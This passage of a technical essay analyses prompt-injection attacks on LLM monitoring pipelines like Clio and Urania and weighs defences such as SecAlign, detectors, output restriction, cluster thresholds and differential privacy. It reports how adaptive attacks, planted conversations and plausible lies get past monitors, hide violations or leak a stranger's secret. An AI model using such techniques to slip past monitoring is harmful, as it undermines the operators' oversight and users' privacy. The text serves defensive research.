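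StruQ reduced the success rate of known hand-written injections to nearly zero, but an automatic search that adjusts the injected text token by token still succeeded in about 60% of cases.

SecAlign, a later method from the same group, keeps the special tokens and the filter but trains the model on pairs of answers. Each pair belongs to a prompt *x* that contains an injected order. One answer, y₊, does what the operator asked, and the other, y₋, does what the injected text asked. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

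−log σ( β · [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the quantity is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model favours the operator's answer over the injected one more than it did at the start. Pandya and colleagues report that SecAlign reduced the success rates of both hand-written injections and the token-by-token search to nearly zero.

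Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers reported that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 2% of the time. The training doesn't seem to have made the model less useful on AgentDojo. In Nasr and colleagues' runs, it completed 73% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the original Llama model.

The main drawback of StruQ and SecAlign is that the operator needs access to the model's weights and has to repeat the training for each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI can do this because they train their own models. The training may also make a monitoring model's descriptions less complete, which these tests don't measure. The extractor has to describe users' requests in detail, but the training teaches it to disregard instructions in the data. It should learn only not to carry them out, but a small model might also start leaving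 them out of its descriptions. An operator would have to repeat the accuracy checks on ordinary conversations before relying on the retrained model.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Pandya and colleagues attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' weights. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer began with a word the attacker had chosen. Against StruQ, the older token-by-token search and their own method together succeeded in 38 of 40 cases on a Mistral model and 31 of 40 on Llama 3. Against SecAlign, their method succeeded in 75% of cases on Mistral and 20% on Llama 3 when the attacker could add 20 tokens, and in 82.5% on Mistral and 72.5% on Llama 3 with 35 tokens.

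SecAlign's developers tested it against attacks of 20 tokens. That limit is unrealistic for a monitoring pipeline, where a user can write thousands of words. Pandya and colleagues recommend that tests show how the success rate grows with the length of the attack, since a good defence should still work against longer attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the AgentDojo tests, a program proposed an injected text, observed the model's response and revised the text, up to 800 times per scenario. The table compares this adaptive attack with a fixed template. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defence, as a measure of how much the defence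 impairs normal use.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Instructions repeated at the end | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
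| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test with only that attack would have made the model look perfectly safe. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, differences of a few points between rows could be chance, but this drop is too large for that. It's unclear why spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini and not Gemini. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas the original method marks the untrusted text, so they may have tested a different version.

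The automated adaptive attack succeeded on 96% of the scenarios against Meta SecAlign and in every case tried against StruQ. In a competition with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the automated attack had also attempted, while the attack succeeded on 69% of them.

In most of these tests, the attacker tries to make an assistant send an email or change a file. DataSentinel is a detector that plants a secret phrase and checks whether the model can still repeat it. One test of it is closer to monitoring, because the model's task was to classify texts, for example as positive or negative in tone. The attacker wanted the model to sort them into spam and normal messages instead. The attack got past the detector every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The successful text redefined what the model's task meant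 rather than telling the model to abandon it.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they are still vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of attacks when the attacker could use all its allotted attempts, and 87% when it could make only 150. The strongest attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, so better models help attackers as well as defenders. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because few researchers publish attack programs that others can rerun.

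Smaller open models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one, using Qwen3-4B. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Defences that did best against fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The researchers attribute this to training examples that cover too few attack strategies, and to defences that judge text in isolation without checking whether the model is still doing its task. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, even against attacks that aren't adapted to them.

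*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a program that checked each answer before the user received it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is easy when the program can search for a known secret, but a false facet about gardening contains no forbidden string. A monitoring pipeline would therefore gain more from fixed output formats, which limit what the model can write.

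### An attacker who sees no result

The attackers in these tests saw what the model did with each attempt, which a user of a monitored assistant doesn't see. This feedback makes a large difference. Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 attempts for their first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, 37 against Meta SecAlign and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, not counting scenarios where they never succeeded. They also found that telling the program only whether an attempt had worked would have left it searching more or less at random, so they gave it the model's output and a score from 1 to 10.

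Suppose a user has ten candidate texts, of which one works 90% of the time and the others never do. With feedback, the user can find the one that works and then succeed 90% of the time. Without feedback, the user must pick at random and succeeds 9% of the time. Withholding feedback therefore helps protect against someone who wants to hide violations, because each violating conversation needs a text that works. It helps much less against someone who wants to influence a cluster's name, because one success may be enough. That person can plant a different text in each of ten conversations and have a 90% chance that the extractor carries one of them into a facet.

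Both attackers can also practise on a copy of the pipeline, as Annamalai and colleagues did. In 2024 Anthropic offered customers the model that the extractor used, so anyone could have tried thousands of texts on that step with complete feedback. Tests by adaptive attackers are therefore a fair guide to what the user can achieve on the copy. The success rate in the real pipeline would be lower, though nobody has measured by how much, because the user would still have to guess the analyst's question and the current model.

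An operator can make this practice less useful by monitoring with a model that it doesn't sell. Training such as SecAlign's would make the model more resistant to injection and also different from the public version. Companies that monitor with open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, use models that attackers can also get. Pandya and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and the entire prompt, and they concede that the second assumption is often unrealistic. Both assumptions would hold for a company that used an unmodified open-weight model and published its prompts.

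Keeping the defence secret seems to help less. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. Their attack program succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model when given no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given full details. The participants in their competition weren't told about any defences either, although they could watch the model's reasoning and actions.

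### Detecting injected text

A detector reads the conversation separately and reports whether it contains an injection. Guard models current in 2026 can do this very well on fixed examples. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied a system in which a language model reads the opinions of about five people on a policy question and writes a statement of the group's view. In each test he replaced one opinion with an injected text meant to sway the statement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 99.31% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions, while Qwen3Guard did substantially worse.

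If this detection rate held for conversations, it would be well above the 82% at which adding such text stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example of the hypothetical service. But the injected texts were variations on 40 that the researchers had written, and nobody had adapted them to the detector. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers will study any detector whose design is public. Nasr and colleagues report that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 71% of adaptive ones succeed, and the other three detectors let at least 90% of adaptive attacks through.

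The false-alarm rate of zero needs some caution too. It comes from 239 policy questions with three to six opinions each, or roughly 1,000 opinions. If the true false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 1,000 genuine opinions is

(1 − r)^1000

This is still 5% when *r* is 0.3%, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. In the invented service with 1,000,000 conversations, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms. If 200 violators added injected text and the detector found 199 of them, only about one flag in 16 would be correct. Conversations may also be harder for the detector than opinions about the minimum wage, because they contain many legitimate instructions.

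The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with a flag. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, two of the detectors cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, because a false alarm could interrupt harmless work. A monitoring pipeline can instead record the flag as one more facet and continue describing the conversation as usual.

If the pipeline silently dropped conversations that the detector flags, a violator could remove a conversation from the record with a clumsy injection that every detector recognizes, even if it wouldn't work on the extractor. Deleting only the flagged passage avoids this problem, but it destroys evidence of an attempt to influence the monitor. It could also remove the main subject of an honest conversation, for example when a developer has pasted in a prompt for her own classifier.

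Deleting injected text doesn't necessarily correct the result either. When Gudiño-Rosero replaced each flagged text with a note that an opinion had been deleted, the share of group statements that took the wrong position fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. The detector had removed nearly all of the injected texts, so most of the remaining errors must have come from how the model, a small version of Llama, handled the other opinions. Clio's summarizer has a different task and reads 50 facets instead of five opinions, so the effect may differ in size there.

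With flags, an analyst can see how much a result depends on suspicious conversations. If a cluster has 1,000 conversations and the detector flags 50, the analyst can report a size between 950 and 1,000. The operator can also run the summarizer with and without the flagged facets and check whether the cluster's name changes substantially. A small change would mean little, because the summarizer's wording varies from run to run. In a safety run, the reviewer can receive the flag with the conversation, which gives them a reason to open a conversation that the attacker hopes they will ignore.

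The flag should come from a separate model call with its own question, because text that misleads the extractor may also keep it from reporting a problem. A separate detector can fail too, whether it reads the text or, as some do, the model's internal activations, but the user needs text that gets past both the extractor and the detector.

### Why false statements get through

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they wouldn't help when Marta tells Claude that her bakery is imaginary and the notice is an exercise for a class. Spotlighting would correctly mark her statement as data. The instruction hierarchy would give it the lowest rank, but it doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. A model trained with StruQ or SecAlign would find only her request to Claude, which it would correctly describe without carrying it out. A detector would find no injected instructions to flag.

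The extractor can't disregard what users say about themselves, because its task is to describe their conversations and their statements are most of the evidence. It might detect a detail that doesn't fit a class exercise, but only if Marta left one in.

These methods also depend on a distinction between orders and false statements that is not always clear. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past detectors contained no clear attempt to override anything. Some, for example, described an invented office rule that implied the model had to comply. A detector strict enough to catch these would also flag many honest messages that describe real rules. Training against orders may therefore lead attackers to present the same demands as facts.

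Recent models already resist injected orders better than they resist misleading context. In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests, the narrowing sentence got 56% of harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra. It is an ordinary question to the assistant and contains no instructions for the judge, so further training against injected orders would probably do little to stop it.

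## Limiting what one conversation can change

No method of hardening the model stops every injected order, and none stops a plausible lie. An operator can assume that users will sometimes fool the model, and design the pipeline to reduce the damage by limiting what the model can write and how much any one conversation counts.

### Answers too short for a sentence

If a program accepts only answers from a list of *n*, each answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes or no.

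| Output | Possible answers | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| One label from OpenAI's longest list | 333 | 8.4 |
| Up to five keywords from a list of 200 | 2.6 billion | 31 |
| A free-text facet of 100 tokens | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | about 1,560 |

The last row uses the facet length that Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

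Whether the next model could read the answer as an instruction matters more than the number of bits. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a model that reads untrusted text pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. They also keep lists of values short, since a long list of numbers could encode a message for the next model to decode. In their online shopping example, the model that decides what to buy receives two numbers for each customer review instead of the text. One is a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product.

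Injection success fell to zero in all three of Jacob and colleagues' case studies because the design keeps injected sentences from reaching the model that acts. A dishonest review can still receive a score of 10, but the researchers exclude such misleading content from the attacks they consider.

Part of Clio already works like this. Anthropic tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric facets, so no later model has to read them as text. Restricting the output protects the later models and the analyst from the attacker's wording, but the verdict itself is as easy to change as before. A violator only needs the screener to answer "no" instead of "yes" to remove the conversation from every later step.

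Numbers also need an allowed range. In the earlier example, 250 false estimates of 1,000 hours doubled the average across 250,000 conversations. If the program rejects anything above 40 hours, the same 250 conversations can raise the average only from 1 hour to about 1.04.

### Keeping conversations apart

An injection can do more harm when one model call handles several people's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

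Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' map-reduce pattern uses a separate model call for each document and then combines the results. When an agent looks for invoices, for example, each call reads one file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get that file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a real one. The case closest to monitoring is their use of the pattern to summarize product reviews. Each call sorts one review into fixed categories such as "easy to use", and a later step adds up the results. A dishonest reviewer can get their own review placed in every category but can't affect how the system classifies anyone else's.

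Clio follows half of this pattern. The extractor reads each conversation in a separate call, so text in Marta's transcript can't change another user's facet. But the summarizer reads 50 free-text facets together, so an instruction in one could affect the description of all the others.

An operator could make the combining step harder to tamper with by splitting the 50 facets into five groups of ten and having a separate call name each group. The operator would keep a name only if at least three of the five calls agreed on it. The table compares the two arrangements for a large cluster.

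| Planted share of the cluster | Planted text in the single sample of 50 | Planted text in at least three of five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 92% | 32% |
| 20% | over 99% | 99% |

These are the chances that the text could determine the name, and the model would still have to follow any instructions in it. The extra calls would cost little, since all the models after the extractor together accounted for less than $4 of the $48.81 for a run. Accuracy is the bigger concern, because ten facets are a weaker basis for a name than 50, and a program would have to judge whether two differently worded names agree.

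Isolation can also help within a conversation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a topic filter that gives one yes or no for a whole message can fail if the user mixes a permitted question with a forbidden one. A screener that gives one verdict on a long transcript has the same weakness. If it reads each exchange separately, an injection in the third exchange has no effect on the verdict for the seventh, although a user could repeat the injection every time. Separate screening increases the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the conversation. If the chance is 1% per exchange and errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 exchanges has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The screener would also miss violations that only become clear over several exchanges.

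CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) separates data from control more strictly. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a program to carry it out. When the program needs to process untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a custom interpreter that runs the program and enforces rules about what each piece of data may be used for. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even with these restrictions, it is hard to check in advance where information can flow.

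Annamalai and colleagues doubt that such designs suit Clio, because they were developed for agents that carry out tasks and it is unclear how to adapt them to the open-ended analysis of potentially millions of chats. The open-endedness seems a bigger problem than the number of chats, since Clio already makes a separate call for each one. Fixed categories keep planted wording out, but somebody has to choose them before reading the conversations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the categories. A model that drew them from users' conversations would be reading untrusted text again, so an operator would need to give it public chat logs instead or have staff check the list.

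The designs also protect an agent's actions, and Clio takes few. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change what the email says. Clio's cluster descriptions are vulnerable in the same way as that email's text. Its summarizer has no tools to misuse, and the harm comes from a false description reaching an analyst.

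Separation would matter far more if an operator let a monitoring model suspend accounts or open other users' logs. The model with those powers should receive only scores and account numbers, not transcripts or free-text facets. A false score could still get an account wrongly suspended, but an injected sentence couldn't redirect the model to a different account.

### Minimum cluster sizes

An aggregation threshold requires each cluster to include a minimum number of users, so one account can't create a cluster in a research run. Anthropic plans to raise this minimum substantially in future studies, after privacy testers linked a cluster to an open-source project.

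In the hypothetical month with 100 million conversations, the operator samples about one in 400. A planted account that holds ten conversations a day for thirty days has a 53% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. The table shows what an attacker with many accounts needs for a roughly even chance of meeting each threshold without help from honest users.

| Minimum in the sample | Accounts needed | Conversations needed |
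|---|---|---|
| 50 conversations | 67 | 20,000 |
| 50 accounts | 95 | 28,500 |
| 100 accounts | 190 | 57,000 |
| 1,000 accounts | 1,900 | 570,000 |

Counting accounts instead of conversations increases the resources an attacker needs here by less than half, because sampling already spreads the planted conversations over many accounts. Even the attack in the last row requires fewer accounts than the 3,500 in the largest campaign that Anthropic reported, though that campaign may not have used consumer accounts. The operator can't tell from the number of accounts how many people are behind them. Annamalai and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, which an attacker could meet with planted accounts.

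A high minimum also removes honest results. With 1,000 accounts required in a sample of 250,000 conversations, every topic below 0.4% disappears.

Higher thresholds protect better against the attack on a stranger's medical history. With a minimum of 1,000 conversations, the attacker needs 999 planted ones in the sample, and the summarizer's 50 facets would then probably not include the stranger's.

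### Duplicates and account limits

Removing identical conversations only stops an attacker who makes no effort to vary the planted ones. Clio's design does not include this step, according to Annamalai and colleagues, but they prepared for it anyway by varying the wording in a stealthy variant of their attack. Every answer the attacker gave was still correct.

Removing near-copies could increase the share of planted facets in a cluster. Honest facets in a cluster resemble each other because clustering groups similar facets. For example, if a cluster has 90 almost identical facets about shop notices and 10 planted ones with deliberately varied wording, a filter that keeps one facet from each group of near-copies might leave one honest facet and all 10 planted ones. In a safety run, repetition is also useful evidence because it can show that someone is coordinating many accounts. An operator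 would do better to count near-copies and report the number than to delete them.

Limiting how many conversations count per account has a larger effect. Suppose the invented month's 100 million conversations come from 10 million honest accounts, with ten each. The attacker's accounts have 300 each, so each has thirty times the influence of an honest account. If the operator samples one conversation from every account and uses only those, that advantage disappears.

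| Aim | Accounts needed without a limit | Accounts needed with one conversation per account |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a topic from 1% to 2% | 3,400 | 102,000 |
| Raise a topic from 0.01% to 0.02% | 34 | 1,000 |

The first aim now requires far more accounts than Anthropic reported for any of the campaigns described earlier. The second is still feasible for a well-organized group. The limit also means the study measures something closer to the share of users than the share of conversations, so someone who uses the assistant all day counts no more than someone who tried it once. Analysts may prefer that, but they can't compare the results with those of earlier studies that counted every conversation.

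The same idea works for the summarizer's sample. If each account can supply at most one of the 50 facets, a single heavy user can't dominate a description, though a network with hundreds of accounts still can.

### A mathematical limit on influence

Differential privacy puts a number on how much one record can matter. Take two collections of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an additional conversation. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

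Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε is close to 0, the output is almost equally likely with or without the additional conversation. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, and applying the inequality *m* times gives the limit for *m* additional conversations:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

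Suppose a cluster description has a 1% chance of mentioning gardening when there is no prompt injection. The table gives the highest chance that pure differential privacy allows after an injection.

| Planted conversations in the sample | ε = 0.04 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.5% | no limit |
| 50 | 7.4% | no limit |
| 100 | 55% | no limit |
| 116 | no limit | no limit |

An attacker may achieve much less than these ceilings, but with enough planted conversations, the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome. The noise stops giving a simple count much protection well before that point. If an operator used all of ε = 0.04 on one count, the random error would average about 25 conversations, and 1,000 planted ones would still raise the count by 1,000.

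The guarantee is much stronger when an attacker wants a stranger's secret. It holds for any collection of other conversations, so planting more text does not weaken the limit on what one honest conversation reveals. The limit weakens only if the stranger has discussed the secret in more than one conversation. With 20 such conversations in the sample, the factor at ε = 0.04 rises from 1.04 to 2.2.

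### How Urania writes descriptions from keywords

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to Clio because Clio produces rich text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a system from Google Research, get around this by letting only keywords through to the model that writes the description:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in its own call, and an embedding model turns the summary into coordinates.
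2. A differentially private version of k-means finds cluster centres, and each conversation goes to the nearest one.
3. A program adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
5. A program counts the keywords, adds noise to every count and keeps the most frequent.
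6. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

The total ε is εc + εhist + εsize, the amounts used by the private clustering, keyword counts and sizes. The last step adds nothing because it processes only results that are already private.

The keyword list stops an injected instruction from reaching the last model, even without noise. A user who gets the extractor to copy a sentence gains nothing, because the sentence isn't on the list. The noise hides whether any one conversation contributed a keyword. Fifty planted conversations can still add 50 to the count for each of five keywords, which could decide the description of a small cluster.

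Users may be able to manipulate the list itself. In some versions, Liu and colleagues build it from users' conversations, keeping terms that enough conversations share, and then have a language model shorten it. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and five keywords per conversation, their formula gives a cut-off of 55 conversations, so about 55 planted conversations in the sample would have an even chance of getting a term onto the list before it is shortened. An operator can prevent this by building the list from public chat logs. At the one privacy setting where Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches, the public list covered 51% of topics and a list from private conversations covered 46%.

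Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 for all aggregate statistics, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They write that the differential privacy guarantee makes it impossible for prompt injection to cause the model to reveal sensitive data. That is roughly right for a secret that appears in one conversation, but the guarantee only limits the probability of a leak, and it doesn't ensure that the descriptions are accurate.

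### Urania under attack, and what the noise costs

Annamalai and colleagues tried their medical attack on a version of Urania. The table shows how often the attacker's answer was correct when the attacker could decline to answer.

| System | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

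The attacker does worse against Urania because noise can add a disease to a cluster's description that nobody in the cluster mentioned, and the attacker can't tell it from one that somebody did mention. With Qwen models and ε = 50, the noise no longer helped against the attacker.

Annamalai and colleagues deliberately made the test hard on Urania. They left out the filter for small clusters, put every possible disease on the keyword list and published the top keywords directly. They also chose very weak privacy settings, to compare the noise with Clio's privacy auditor. At ε = 25 the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, and any protection came from the particular random noise drawn in the test. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work at the settings an operator would choose. They also give the accuracy of the attacker's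 answers but not how many of the targets the attacker could answer for.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and found that stronger settings made it much less useful. They ran a simplified Clio on the same chats and measured what share of Clio's topics Urania also found. The totals in the table include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found |
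|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | – | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering algorithm, which places many centres far from any conversation when ε is small, and they hope better algorithms will help. *SHIP* (2026), a newer pipeline with the same kind of guarantee, includes Urania among its baselines. More data also helps, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues' clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations, compared with about 150 in the simplified Clio.

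Without noise, the keyword method still found 91% of the topics (first row of the table), so most of the loss comes from the noise. An operator who worries mainly about injected wording could therefore keep the keyword list and do without differential privacy.

Using keywords loses detail, however. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on its keyword list. Language models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62 to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the missing detail. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

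Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers single conversations, and they leave a per-user version as an open problem. A per-user version would also help against planting, because an account with 300 conversations would count as one record instead of 300. However, an attacker with 1,900 accounts would still have 1,900 records.

Differential privacy would defeat the purpose of a safety run. It keeps any one conversation from noticeably changing the output, and a safety team is often looking for a single conversation or account.

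## Checks by other models, human reviewers and outside auditors

An operator that expects users to fool a monitoring model some of the time can add a second check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks fail on the same conversations. If one check misses a share *a* of violations and the other a share *b*, the share that both miss is

ab + φ √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each check misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated (φ = 0), only 1% of violations escape both. At φ = 0.5 the share is 5.5%, and at φ = 1 it is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. A correlation measured on ordinary traffic is probably too low for this purpose, because an attacker looks for text that gets past both checks.

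### Clio's privacy auditor

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy auditor, the model that scores finished cluster descriptions from 1 to 5, on 1,237 examples. Of these, 607 were acceptable descriptions from a real Clio run. The other 630 were acceptable descriptions that models and human annotators had edited to add invented private details, such as names and addresses. A correct score was 3 or higher for the acceptable descriptions and below 3 for the edited ones, and the auditor was right 98% of the time.

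Annamalai and colleagues got a very different result when they gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which their attacker had correctly learned a target's disease. The auditor passed all 163 and gave 57.7% of them the top score of 5. They tried an auditor from the same model family as the rest of the pipeline and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither rejected any of the descriptions.

The edited descriptions in one test contained details that pointed to a person or an organization, while the 163 descriptions in the other gave an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease, but no name. The auditor justified its high scores on the grounds that there were no names or locations, that age and gender are common demographic facts, and that the medical conditions were generic.

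Under Anthropic's scale, a description scores 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 4 if identifying anyone would take substantial extra context. Many people share an age, a gender and a symptom, so a passing score is correct under the scale. But this attacker already has the extra context, because they know who the patient is and need only the disease. A 5 is harder to defend, since it is meant for descriptions with no identifying details, but the cluster would also have passed with a 4.

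Annamalai and colleagues argue that these leaks break the promise made for Clio, because Tamkin and colleagues claim to protect privacy in a broad sense and the extractor's list of forbidden details ends with "and so on". Annamalai and colleagues also extracted access keys from requests that named a company, which is closer to what the scale covers, but they ran the auditor only on the medical clusters.

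Nothing in this test suggests that the auditor followed injected text. It reads only a cluster's name and description, and the planted instructions were aimed at the extractor and the summarizer. The auditor applied its criteria, which allowed these descriptions, so training it to resist injected instructions would not have helped. Anthropic could add a criterion about what a reader who already knows the person would learn, but that would probably also remove many legitimate clusters about health.

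To instruct the auditor, an attacker would first have to make the summarizer write the instruction into a description. This is conceivable, since the stealthy variant of the attack made summarizers reproduce a prewritten sentence, but Annamalai and colleagues did not try it.

Anthropic also used the auditor to measure how well Clio as a whole protects privacy. In a run over 5,000 conversations, the auditor gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the extractor's summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These figures are good evidence that Clio removes names and similar details. But the same model uses the same scale both to remove bad clusters and to measure what is left, so a leak it doesn't recognize would not show up in the figures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could survive if failures are correlated across stages.

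### Second opinions from other models

Using a model from another company as the second check may be somewhat safer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or a base architecture. But errors were also more correlated between accurate models, so two strong models may agree on a wrong answer more often than two weak ones.

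*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which answers people would prefer, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together. No fixed rule it tested worked best for both patterns of shared errors it examined.

Even a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the system that returns probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and using both kinds of judge in sequence brought only small gains. The researchers suggest possible causes including overly literal reading, similar training and conventions that the scoring instructions left unstated, but their data can't distinguish between them.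 If the instructions are the cause, replacing the model won't fix the problem, just as it didn't for Clio's privacy auditor.

All three studies measure ordinary mistakes, and injected orders may carry over less well from one model to another. Annamalai and colleagues worded their planted text differently for each model family. Models also vary in how they react to misleading text, even though a plausible lie gives them all the same false evidence. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, the sentence that narrowed a harmful request worked far more often on GPT-6 Astra than on Jev. An operator would have to measure how often the attacks it expects fool both of its checks, because it can't tell much from who supplies the models.

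### Comparing different signals

Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's ordinary safety classifiers had flagged. The Pearson correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

The clusters on which the signals disagreed were the most useful. A high concern score with few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something. For example, they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Many flags with a low score suggested false alarms, as with harmless requests for help choosing a profile picture.

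For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct, which is reasonable when nobody is interfering with the score. But if a network of accounts used injected text to lower its concern scores while the classifiers kept flagging it, its cluster would look like another set of false alarms. Staff might then make the classifiers less sensitive to conversations that were correctly flagged.

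The comparison also works only if the injected text affects just one of the signals. The classifiers and the model that assigns the concern score read the same conversations. If the text causes both to miss the harm, their results agree and the cluster is grouped with the harmless ones.

A program can count an account's conversations and the accounts in a cluster without relying on a model to read the text, so nothing a user writes to the monitoring model changes those counts. Anthropic's staff used such patterns in two more cases. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated, though it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that kind. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to discover that their owners were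 reselling access to Claude.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these networks, including the one that asked for search-engine keywords, used formats that string matching would have missed. Clio grouped them because their conversations had similar meanings. This works against attackers who share injected text, because copying it into many conversations makes those conversations more alike.

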